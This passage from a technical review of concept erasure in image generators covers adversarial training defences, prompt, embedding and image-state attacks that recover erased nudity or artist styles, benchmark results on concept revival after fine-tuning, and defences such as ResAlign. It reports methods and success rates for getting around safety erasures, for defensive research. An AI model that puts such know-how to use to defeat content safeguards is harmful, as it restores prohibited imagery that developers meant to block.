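Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ shows how the loss responds to a change in each weight. If the two attacks depend on the weights in similar ways, the product of the gradients is positive and the step also weakens $b$. If they depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and $b$ remains as effective as before. The product can also be negative, and then training against one attack helps the other. That may have happened with RACE, since CCE recovered Van Gogh's style from the RACE-defended model more often than from the undefended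 one.

AdvUnlearn uses a looser version of this objective, because its inner search does not directly maximise the developer's loss. Its set $A$ consists of the concept's name preceded by one learned embedding. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on attacks not used in training. Two text-searching attacks, PEZ and PH2P, recovered nudity in 3.52 and 5.63 per cent of attempts, far less often than UnlearnDiffAtk or CCE.

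Zhang and colleagues regard UnlearnDiffAtk as unseen because it searches differently from their training procedure. But training on embeddings still covers part of what a text search can find, because the text encoder first looks up an embedding for each token. By contrast, many of the embeddings CCE can use may lie far from any that the training search reached.

Even within $A$, protection depends on how thorough the inner search is. When Zhang and colleagues cut the search from thirty steps per training iteration to one, each iteration took 12 seconds instead of 79, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 21.13 to 28.87 per cent.

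Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, found a similar limit when they added RECE's kind of adversarial editing to their own method. The addition cut the success rate for nudity from 24 to 1 per cent on MMA's strings and from 20 to 0 per cent on Ring-A-Bell's, but only from 75 to 45 per cent against UnlearnDiffAtk. All three attacks belong to the same family, but UnlearnDiffAtk searches against the edited model itself, so it can look for whatever the edit missed.

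### The guidance formula in numbers

A toy example shows how little a defence achieves if it changes only the model's response to a concept's name. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference a prompt makes to the model's prediction by the guidance scale. The concept signal is the part of that difference that leads towards the prohibited concept. If the signal is 0.4 and the scale is 7.5, the push towards the concept is $7.5 \times 0.4 = 3.0$.

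Suppose a defence makes the prediction for the concept's name equal to the prediction for an empty prompt. The signal for that name falls to 0, and so does the push. Any other condition that carries a signal of 0.4, such as a learned embedding, still produces a push of 3.0. In a real model, a related word would probably lose part of its signal too, because the model processes both words with the same weights. The table includes a synonym that loses three quarters of its signal.

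| Condition | Signal before | Signal after | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A close synonym | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| An unaffected embedding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

A stronger defence of the name, such as ESD's, does not solve this because it leaves the embedding unaffected. Even if the signal for the name became −0.4, making its push −3.0, the embedding would still produce a push of 3.0.

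The image state needs a separate term. Along the same direction, the combined prediction is

$$u(z_t) + 7.5\,s(z_t, c)$$

where $s$ is the concept signal and $u$ is the push that comes from the image state alone, with an empty prompt. When generation starts from pure noise, $u$ is close to zero for most concepts, because nothing in the noise suggests them. When the image state already contains the concept, $u$ can be large, because the network tends to sharpen whatever is in a half-finished picture. The defence has set $s$ to zero for one name and left $u$ as it was. The prompt no longer pushes the picture towards the concept, but nothing removes the concept from it either.

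SPEED comes close to this toy defence in practice. It redirects the concept of nudity to an empty text, and Li, Wang and colleagues generate their test pictures with a guidance scale of 7.5. They also add a constraint that keeps the edited layers' output for an empty prompt unchanged, because every generation uses that output and changing it could damage unrelated pictures. If the constraint held exactly, the edited model would respond to every image state as the original does when the prompt is empty, so the edit would give no protection against an attack that used no text. For nudity, they had to relax the constraint to make the calculation work, so it holds only approximately.

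### Learning the marks of known attacks

A defence may do well against known attacks by responding to features that have little to do with the prohibited content. Some prompt filters, for example, probably respond to odd text.

The clearest demonstration comes from image classifiers, the networks that label pictures. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on pictures that attacks had altered in three ways. Most such attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. The classifier learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these pictures are zero, so a small change to one of them had no effect, and the gradient gave the attacks no useful information. Larger changes to a few pixels could still fool the classifier, but the attacks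 used in training could not find them. The classifier therefore seemed to resist all three kinds of change, but its accuracy was only 52 per cent under attacks that did not need a gradient.

Training does not always find such a shortcut, even when one is available. Rotating a picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a system could use these to detect rotated pictures and send them to a classifier trained on rotations. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the best possible average result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The single network they trained on both rotations and pixel changes did worse, so it had evidently not learned to do this.

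For concept erasure, this cause is still a conjecture. When AdvUnlearn stops a prompt search, its edit may have removed the inputs that produce the concept or only made them harder for that kind of search to find, and a low success rate is consistent with either.

### Cutting the link and keeping the ability

There is much better experimental evidence that erasure often breaks the link between text and a concept but leaves the model able to generate that concept. Lu et al. and Shi et al. probed edited image generators and often recovered the erased concepts, although some of their probes supplied part of the concept.

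SPEED shows that a small change can be enough to make a concept seem to disappear. Each cross-attention layer has a key matrix, which mainly affects where things appear, and a value matrix, which mainly affects what they look like. Li, Wang and colleagues edited these separately and together to erase Van Gogh's style. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the requested style was 28.75 in the original model. It fell to 27.67 when they edited only the keys, 26.29 when they edited only the values, and 26.24 when they edited both. Editing the values alone therefore produced almost all of the measured effect.

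Thirty people also judged whether the value-only edit had removed Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob from a sample of pictures, and on average 98.47 per cent of their answers were yes. But for nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts before adversarial editing was added. The two results concern different concepts, but they show that success on ordinary requests is weak evidence of robustness.

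Developers have good reason to leave most of the model unchanged, because they want it to keep producing other pictures. SPEED keeps the response to an empty prompt close to the original, AdvUnlearn does the same for harmless prompts, and AEGIS penalises any change from the starting weights. These preservation terms maintain utility, but they may also preserve the layers that can still draw the targeted concept. The effect on those layers is an inference, because the attacks reported for all three methods enter through text or embeddings. A direct test would vary the strength of the preservation term and measure recovery of the concept from an image state.

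### Putting the defence in a removable part

Some methods, such as Receler and CPE, keep the protection in separate modules that are added to the model and trained adversarially. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that these methods are particularly vulnerable to white-box attacks, because an attacker with access to the model can exploit the added modules to get around the erasure. In *AEGIS*, a separate paper on concept erasure, Li and colleagues make the same objection to SPM, which attaches a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged.

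The risk follows from the design, because a user can remove a detachable part. But the SPEED paper does not measure how much protection is lost. It gives white-box success rates for most methods but none for Receler or CPE. Both methods did well against black-box attack strings. MMA succeeded in 7 per cent of attempts against Receler and 1 per cent against CPE, while Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 1 per cent and 0 per cent respectively.

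Removing a defence also cannot explain attacks that succeed while it is still in place. Li and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from Receler in 64.79 per cent of attempts, and the attack, as they describe it, does not involve removing the module. CCE likewise succeeded against AdvUnlearn with AdvUnlearn's edited text encoder still in place.

SPM also adjusts the strength of its adapter according to how closely the prompt resembles the erased concept, and this may be a more important weakness than its removability. The adjustment protects unrelated pictures, but Li, Wang and colleagues note that it makes the adapter work much like a text filter. The adapter would then do little to block an input that did not resemble the concept by SPM's measure. In Li and colleagues' nudity tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against SPM in 91.55 per cent of attempts. That result fits the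 explanation, but it does not show how much of the failure came from the adjustable strength.

### Redirecting the concept to a poor substitute

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on what the model learns to produce in place of the concept. Many methods erase a single word, such as "nudity", and calculate the replacement from that word alone. Because people can refer to the same thing in many ways, Li and colleagues treat a concept as a cluster of related words. They argue that an edit based on one word near the edge of the cluster can leave much of the rest intact.

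They tested part of this by measuring distances between the model's noise predictions for different words. In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" gave similar predictions, while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. After ESD had erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had moved well away from the original model's, while those for the other three words had changed much less.

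Their mathematical result covers only the word that the method erases. Let $\Delta$ be the squared distance between the original model's predictions for that word and for its substitute. If training brings the edited model to within a squared distance $\delta$ of the substitute, where $\delta < \Delta$, then the prediction for the erased word must have moved by at least

$$(\sqrt{\Delta} - \sqrt{\delta})^2$$

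For example, with $\Delta = 9$ and $\delta = 1$, the squared movement is at least 4. This guarantees a change for "nudity", but gives no lower bound for "erotic" or for a string that an attack finds. The result therefore supports the starting point of the explanation, but not the claim about the cluster.

AEGIS replaces the fixed word in ESD's formula with a learned embedding, which Li and colleagues call an adversarial erasure target. Training keeps updating this embedding so that it stays close to both the original model's and the edited model's version of the concept. ESD's formula then moves the model away from this target. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity. All the methods in the table, including the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, edit the denoising network.

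| Method | Without the new target | With the new target |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05 | 26.06 |
| AdvUnlearn, network version | 64.79 | 5.63 |
| AEGIS | 52.11 | 8.45 |

All three methods improve substantially, which is good experimental evidence that the choice of target matters. The reason is less certain. Li and colleagues "guess" that poor targets cause the vulnerability and "hypothesize" that adversarial prompts lie near the centre of the cluster. The paper also describes the new target as close to that centre in one place and far from it in another. Part of the confusion may come from ESD's formula, which reverses the direction of the target. The distance measurements fit their explanation, but the new target could also work simply because it makes the training problem harder.

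It is also unclear whether a better target helps against other attack families. Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, all of which search for a prompt. Their account may explain why an edit stops one wording and misses another, but the results do not show that it explains failures against attacks that use learned embeddings or image states.

AEGIS gave less protection on a newer base model. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 26.76 per cent of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 8.45 per cent on version 1.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data leave its concepts more entangled, but they did not test this separately.

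### What researchers found in image classifiers

Researchers found the same problem in image classifiers several years earlier. An attack makes a limited change to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. An $\ell_\infty$ limit restricts how much any one pixel can change, so the attack makes small changes to many pixels. An $\ell_1$ limit restricts the total change, so the attack can change a few pixels a lot.

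Tramèr and Boneh proved that resistance to one kind of change can rule out resistance to another. Their proof uses artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is random, with an average of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

An example with label +1 might have 100 weak features with $\eta = 0.2$. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is safe from an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.4, which is too small to reverse that feature's value of 1. But an $\ell_1$ change of 2 can turn the value from +1 to −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is vulnerable to the $\ell_\infty$ change instead. Their sum is 20 on average, and an $\ell_1$ change of 2 lowers it only to 18, but an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.4 to every feature lowers it by 40, to −20.

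The theorem shows that a better classifier cannot avoid this conflict. With limits of $2\eta$ for $\ell_\infty$ and 2 for $\ell_1$, every possible classifier has an average error of at least one half under the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that real pictures are much more complex than this data, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

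Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a milder version of it. A classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks labelled 71.0 per cent of pictures correctly under those attacks. When the attacker could use either an $\ell_\infty$ or an $\ell_1$ change for each picture, accuracy fell to 16.4 per cent. Training on $\ell_1$ attacks carried over much better, with 53.1 per cent accuracy in the same test.

Training on both attacks raised the figure to 61.1 per cent. Without a conflict between the two, a single model could have reached 66.2 per cent, the accuracy of the $\ell_1$-trained model under the $\ell_1$ attack. The jointly trained classifier labelled every training picture correctly, so its robustness had failed to carry over to new pictures.

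Even classifiers trained on two kinds of attack were less accurate when the attacks were combined. A classifier trained on both $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations was 65.7 per cent accurate when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but 56.0 per cent accurate when the attacker could mix weaker versions of the two. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes had a much smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

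Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, looked at attacks that were absent from training altogether. They trained 48 classifiers on 100 kinds of object and tested them with eight attacks. Six of these served as the unforeseen attacks: $\ell_1$ changes, warping, changes to the compressed form of a JPEG picture, and artificial fog, snow and textured noise. For each attack $B$, they calculated

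$$100 \times \frac{\text{the classifier's total accuracy under } B}{\text{the best total accuracy from training on } B}$$

over six attack strengths. A score near 100 means that the classifier does about as well as one trained specifically for that attack. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the overall size of the change, measured as a straight-line distance.

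| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | $\ell_\infty$ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, strength 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, strength 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, strength 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, strength 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ together | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

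Some protection does carry over. Training on $\ell_2$ attacks raised the average score against unforeseen attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, and helped against every attack except fog. But a developer who compares classifiers only on the attack they were trained against may choose one that is worse against new attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the strength of $\ell_\infty$ training from 4 to 16, the $\ell_\infty$ score rose by 17 points, but the average for unforeseen attacks fell by almost 5.

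Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to $\ell_2$ training doubled the computing power needed but raised average accuracy against unforeseen attacks by only 0.2 points. Training on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, without adversarial training, raised that average from 13.2 to 23.2 for one type of network. It also slightly raised accuracy on unattacked images, to 95.1 per cent, whereas adversarial training lowered it.

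A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), compares Tramèr and Boneh's method with another way of training one classifier against several kinds of change. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal studied attacks that the developer has not anticipated. In 2023, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues published MultiRobustBench, a benchmark for testing classifiers against multiple attacks.

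### Where the comparison breaks down

The classifier results support the general account, since protection spread to some attacks but not others, and stronger training sometimes reduced the spread. They are a less reliable guide to what is possible for image generators, because every attack in these studies enters through the picture, while an attack on a generator can enter through the text, an embedding or the image state. Protection may fail to carry over simply because nobody trained the model on the other route, even if protecting one route does not weaken another.

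Tramèr and Boneh's theorem therefore does not show that a generator must choose between resisting prompt attacks and resisting image-state attacks. For Van Gogh's style, STEREO did better than ESD against all three attack families that Xiang and colleagues tested, which is some evidence against such a conflict.

The limits on an attack also differ. Classifier researchers usually restrict the size of the change so that a person would still give the picture its original label. A learned embedding has no such natural limit. If $A$ included every possible embedding, a developer would have to block the concept even when the embedding itself supplied much of the information about it. That might be impossible without also preventing people from teaching the model harmless new objects.

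The two kinds of defence also have different goals. A classifier must still recognise an object under attack, whereas a generator is supposed to lose the ability to draw the prohibited concept. If a developer could remove that ability completely, all attacks that rely on it would fail, including untested ones. Classifiers have no equivalent solution because they need to recognise objects to do their task. The difficulty for generators is removing one concept without damaging others, as the results for gradient ascent showed.

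Finally, the classifier studies assume that the weights stay fixed after training, whereas people often train open image generators further.

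## Does the protection survive ordinary fine-tuning?

People fine-tune open image models to teach them a new face, a drawing style or a company's products. Defences against prompt attacks, such as Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn, are designed for a finished model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so it tests whether a defence generalises even when nobody is attacking the model.

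Let $\theta$ be the weights of the defended model, and $h(\theta)$ the share of harmful pictures it produces on some set of prompts. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$, harmfulness changes by roughly

$$\nabla_\theta h(\theta)\cdot\delta$$

The person doing the fine-tuning chooses $\delta$ to improve the harmless pictures, and that goal does not keep $h$ low. The product could have either sign, so only an experiment can show what happens to a particular defence. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), an early paper on the problem, described it as a new kind of vulnerability, in which training a model on something else restores a concept it had unlearned.

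### Eleven defences and three kinds of fine-tuning

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made the widest comparison in their benchmark, *SPQR*. They applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each resulting model on harmless data, and measured harmfulness before and after fine-tuning. They call the person who does such fine-tuning an "unintentional attacker", someone who doesn't know which concepts the developer erased and doesn't want to restore them.

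They fine-tuned at three intensities. The lightest trained only LoRA adapters, for one to three passes through the data. The middle one trained the cross-attention layers for three to eight passes, and the heaviest trained the whole denoising network for ten to twenty. The general data were about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO. The multilingual data had captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, and the domain data were artistic pictures and medical scans.

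The table gives robustness scores for eight of the methods. Higher scores are better, and the last two columns are averages after the heaviest fine-tuning.

| Method | General data, whole network | General data, cross-attention | General data, LoRA | Multilingual data | Domain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
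| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

This ranking nearly reverses the order under prompt attacks. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, AdvUnlearn and STEREO stopped almost every prompt search, while RECE often failed to protect Van Gogh's style. Here RECE comes first and AdvUnlearn second from last. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the prompt attacks were mostly aimed at getting nudity or an artist's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas SPQR uses version 1.5 and its prompts also cover violence, weapons and blood.

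The base model probably matters less than the choice of prompts. Alam and colleagues repeated the test for four methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. After fine-tuning on general data, AdvUnlearn scored 0.167 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.179 on SDXL, while UCE scored 0.937 and 0.861.

For most methods, LoRA did less harm than training the whole network. Alam and colleagues suggest that this is because an adapter can change the model in only a few directions. But the LoRA runs were also much shorter, so the main comparison can't separate the two explanations. A smaller experiment gives better evidence because it varied the adapter's rank, which sets how many directions it can change. Raising the rank from 4 to 16 lowered UCE's score from 0.923 to 0.671 and ESD's from 0.981 to 0.867.

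AdvUnlearn did badly even with LoRA. Alam and colleagues attribute this to a narrow safety mechanism that isn't built deeply into the model. There may be a more specific reason. AdvUnlearn in its standard form edits only the text encoder, but the heaviest fine-tuning in SPQR updates the denoising network and not the text encoder. If they tested that version, that fine-tuning didn't overwrite the defence. The denoising network may instead have learned to produce coherent images from the altered embeddings, including some that the edit had made useless.

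Their explanation for the methods that did well is also uncertain. They attribute UCE's stability to a contrastive training objective, but UCE involves no training run. Its stability needs another explanation, and so does that of RECE, which builds on UCE.

### How large is the change?

A score of 0.159 looks like a collapse and 0.980 like near-perfect protection. The formula behind the scores gives a different impression. Alam and colleagues calculate

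$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}$$

where $\Delta h$ is harmfulness after fine-tuning minus harmfulness before. If nothing changes, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the score is 0.5. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the model became safer during fine-tuning. After the heaviest fine-tuning on general data, seven of the eleven methods scored above 0.5, and Scissorhands, a method not in the table, was just below it at 0.477. That is hard to square with the "general safety collapse" that Alam and colleagues describe.

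Turning the formula round gives the change that each score implies:

$$\Delta h = \ln\left(\frac{1}{R} - 1\right)$$

If harmfulness ran from 0 to 1, no score could be lower than 0.27 or higher than 0.73, so the published scores must use a wider scale. The benchmark's safety score is $1 - h/100$, which suggests that harmfulness, $h$, is in percentage points. Alam and colleagues publish safety scores but no raw harmfulness figures from before and after fine-tuning, so we use the same formula to work out the starting level. The next table applies this reading to four methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

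| Method | Robustness score | Harmful before (%) | Implied change (points) | Implied harmful after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 6.2 | −3.9 | 2.3 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 7.4 | −2.8 | 4.6 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 10.6 | +1.7 | 12.3 |

On this reading, the changes are small. AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 means fewer than two extra harmful pictures in every hundred. STEREO gets a much lower score than RECE, but it would still be the safer model after fine-tuning. It only appears to fall in the ranking because the score measures a change in harmfulness, while an attack success rate measures the level. AdvUnlearn is last of the four on both measures, and it was already last before fine-tuning.

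The formula also penalises defences that work well from the start. A perfect defence, with no harmful pictures before or after fine-tuning, would score only 0.5. STEREO starts at 0.8 per cent harmful pictures, so it can improve by at most 0.8 points and score at most 0.69.

But STEREO's published score after LoRA fine-tuning is 0.923. SalUn and MACE have the same problem even in the main test, where their scores imply improvements that would take harmfulness below zero. The implied percentages are the most natural reading of the published formula, but they can't be right for every method. Alam and colleagues must have calculated at least some of the scores in another way, or from different prompts than the safety figures.

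Detector error also makes these results less certain. Alam and colleagues used two automatic detectors, NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, and compared their combined results with human labels on 250 pictures. The detectors wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the safe pictures and missed about 11 per cent of the unsafe ones. Much of this error should cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but not if fine-tuning changes how the pictures look. The robustness tables also give no margins of error, so a difference of half a point, as for STEREO, could easily be noise.

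They also have no row for an undefended model. Everyday photographs from COCO contain little violent or explicit content, so training on thousands of them could make almost any model less likely to produce it. That would explain why so many defended models became safer, and it would mean that RECE's high score partly reflects the data rather than the strength of the erasure.

The losses were clearest when Alam and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts. AdvUnlearn scored 0.011 and ESD 0.020, which imply rises of 4.5 and 3.9 percentage points, while RECE scored 0.727. Harmless training can therefore leave a model more exposed to prompt attacks as well as plain requests, though none of these scores implies a rise of more than 4.5 points.

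Small rises can still matter to a service that produces millions of pictures, especially as the operator has no other warning. A company that checked only image quality would have seen an improvement in the main test, where the fine-tuned models followed prompts and produced good pictures at least as well overall as before, whichever defence they had.

SPQR also combines robustness, safety, prompt adherence and image quality into one overall score, their harmonic mean. The text gives RECE's overall score on general data as 0.608, which disagrees with the results table. The scaling of prompt adherence may be the cause. Alam and colleagues define prompt adherence relative to Stable Diffusion 3's score, which would put most methods fairly close to 1, but the supplement lists unscaled values of about 0.3. With the unscaled values, UCE scores only 0.606 overall on Stable Diffusion 2.1, although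 its other three scores are all above 0.92. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the overall one.

### Single concepts come back much more strongly

*The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) studied single concepts, found far larger effects and published the raw figures. The team erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten other concepts, one after another. When the erased concept was the golf ball, the other ten ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. The team used fifty pictures for each of the ten, all from a different image generator. They told that generator to leave out the erased concept where it was likely to appear, and used a classifier to remove any picture that contained it anyway.

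They then asked for the erased concept by name or with prompts that tend to produce it, and used a classifier to check the images for it. The table, from the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, shows how often (in per cent) the concept appeared before and after fine-tuning on all ten concepts. A dash means the supplement has no result.

| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
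|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 18 → 100 | 8 → 44 | 24 → 73 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0 → 5 | 31 → 53 | – |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 28 → 49 | – | 16 → 70 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | – | 15 → 70 | – |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 61 |

Fine-tuning brought dogs back completely after ESD, though none of the training pictures were supposed to show one. Nudity returned in most pictures from all three methods in the last column. Much of the nudity returned early, and after four of the ten concepts the classifier already found it in 76 per cent of ESD's pictures and 53 per cent of Receler's.

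UCE kept objects suppressed fairly well, consistent with its good results in SPQR. It did less well with Van Gogh's style, but that erasure was weak to begin with. The two studies disagree sharply on ESD. Judging by its SPQR score, it produced slightly fewer harmful pictures after fine-tuning on general data, whereas George and colleagues found that nudity tripled.

The training data may explain much of the disagreement. George and colleagues chose to include concepts close to the erased one. Training a model to draw golf clubs is likely to exercise many of the features it needs for golf balls, while COCO photographs have no such connection with nudity. They report that unrelated pictures can also revive a concept, but each model had been trained on both kinds by the end of the ten-concept sequence, so the figures in the table don't show how much the unrelated pictures contributed. The prompts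 differ too, since George and colleagues tested one concept with a small set of prompts likely to bring it back, whereas SPQR averages over several kinds of harm.

A study's definition of revival can hide a large loss of protection. George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier finds it in at least 30 per cent of pictures and the CLIP similarity to the prompt comes within 0.02 of the original model's. The share of Receler's pictures classified as containing nudity rose from 0 to 61 per cent, but their CLIP similarity stayed just below the threshold, so George and colleagues list Receler as stable in their supplement. They also list MACE as stable, although the classifier found nudity in 70 per cent of its pictures. For someone who wants to keep nudity out of a product, the classifier result matters much more than how closely the picture matches the rest of the prompt.

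The concept seems to return because erasure left much of what the model knew in its weights, as the probes by Lu and colleagues also suggested. The pictures used for fine-tuning were screened, so they are less likely than some of those probes to have supplied the concept. Work on image classifiers supports this explanation. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to around 50 per cent. Further training on only the remaining examples could restore accuracy to nearly 100 per cent.

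### Defences that anticipate fine-tuning

If erasure is fragile because developers consider only the weights they release, they could also train for the weights a user will have after fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) do this with ResAlign, introduced in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. They first confirmed that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data could make models treated with leading erasure methods almost as harmful as they were originally. They suspect that these methods make the released weights safe but leave unsafe weights close by that a little training can reach.

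ResAlign minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)]$$

where $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. The first term is low when the model is bad at reconstructing harmful training pictures, much as in gradient ascent. The second, $R$, keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. The term in brackets is the harmfulness that returns during fine-tuning. Collecting the terms gives a simpler form:

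$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \beta\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) + \alpha R(\theta)$$

For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of harmfulness now and harmfulness later, plus the cost of damaging other pictures.

To minimise it, the program has to know how a change to today's weights would affect the model after fine-tuning. Tracing that effect back through every training step would take too much memory. Li, Gu and colleagues instead assume that fine-tuning ends near where it began, and treat its result as the weights $\theta'$ that minimise

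$$L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the user's pictures, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. They set $\gamma$ to 1. The gradient $x$ that the program needs is then the solution of

$$(H + I)\,x = g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of harmfulness at the fine-tuned weights, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ describes how sharply the fine-tuning loss curves around them. A short iterative calculation gives an approximate solution without storing the whole training run.

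With a single weight, the solution is $x = g/(1+H)$. If $g = 3$ and $H = 0.5$, then $x = 2$, and the weight's starting value still strongly influences later harmfulness. If $H = 5$ instead, $x$ falls to 0.5. The user's data then largely determine where the weight ends up, so the developer can do less about it in advance.

ResAlign's approximation suits the short runs that people commonly use to teach a model a face or a style. It may be less suitable for retraining a whole network over many passes, as in the heaviest SPQR setting, because the weights may then move a long way. SPQR's eleven methods don't include ResAlign, so the benchmark doesn't show whether its protection would survive that setting.

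A defence trained on one simulated fine-tuning run could also fail on a different one. Li, Gu and colleagues therefore vary the data, the fine-tuning method and its settings when training ResAlign. This is much like adversarial training with fine-tuning runs in place of prompts, and it is similarly unclear whether the protection holds for runs unlike the simulated ones. They report that ResAlign keeps more of its safety than earlier methods across a wide range of data sets and fine-tuning techniques, and remains effective when some of the user's pictures are harmful. An earlier defence, LCFDSD, is meant to separate harmless and harmful pictures in the model's latent space. In the ResAlign tests, it was only slightly better than ordinary erasure and noticeably damaged permitted pictures.

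Deliberate retraining on prohibited pictures is a harder test. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a defence against it. The paper reports that malicious fine-tuning can make a model relearn an erased concept, even when the erasure method was designed to resist adversarial prompts. A model that withstands harmless fine-tuning may still fail this test, because training directly on the concept supplies the information that the developer removed.

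ResAlign builds resistance into the erasure itself. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a less demanding approach, which hardens a model after another method has erased the concept. It takes 100 training steps and 100 samples of material that the model should retain. Its developers applied it to UCE, Receler and both versions of ESD, with Van Gogh's style and the golf ball as the erased concepts. They expect it to help where a concept would otherwise return and to leave stable erasures intact, but not to repair an erasure that had already failed. UCE's erasure of Van Gogh's style probably counts as such a failure, because George and colleagues' classifier still detected the style in 31 per cent of pictures before any fine-tuning.

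The test of this hardening step uses the same double threshold as George and colleagues, so it could also miss a concept that returns in pictures that don't match the prompt closely. The test also doesn't include nudity, the concept for which that threshold hid the largest losses.

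## Can a defence hold across attack families, and at what cost?

ResAlign strengthens a model against fine-tuning and AdvUnlearn against prompt attacks, but a broad defence has to work however someone reaches the prohibited concept. Some developers have tried to achieve this by removing more of the model's ability to draw the concept, and others by putting several layers of protection in a row so that one can block what another misses. VisualErase has the best published results for the first approach. Seven attacks from three families each succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time against it. It's less clear how much of that result comes from tuning against those same attacks, and how the method affects closely related pictures.

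### Giving the model a different picture to aim for

Most erasure methods change how the model responds to a concept's name. VisualErase, from Xiang and colleagues, instead uses pairs of pictures, in which one picture contains the concept and the other is a copy edited to remove only that concept. A painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic picture of the same view, a celebrity's face becomes an invented one, and a nude figure gets clothes. The team used 1,000 pairs for Van Gogh, 109 for nudity and only 50 for Taylor Swift.

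The denoising network predicts noise, so each pair has to be turned into a noise target. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ be the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ that of the edited copy. The program mixes the original with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions at step $t$. The noise prediction that would lead from there to the edited copy is

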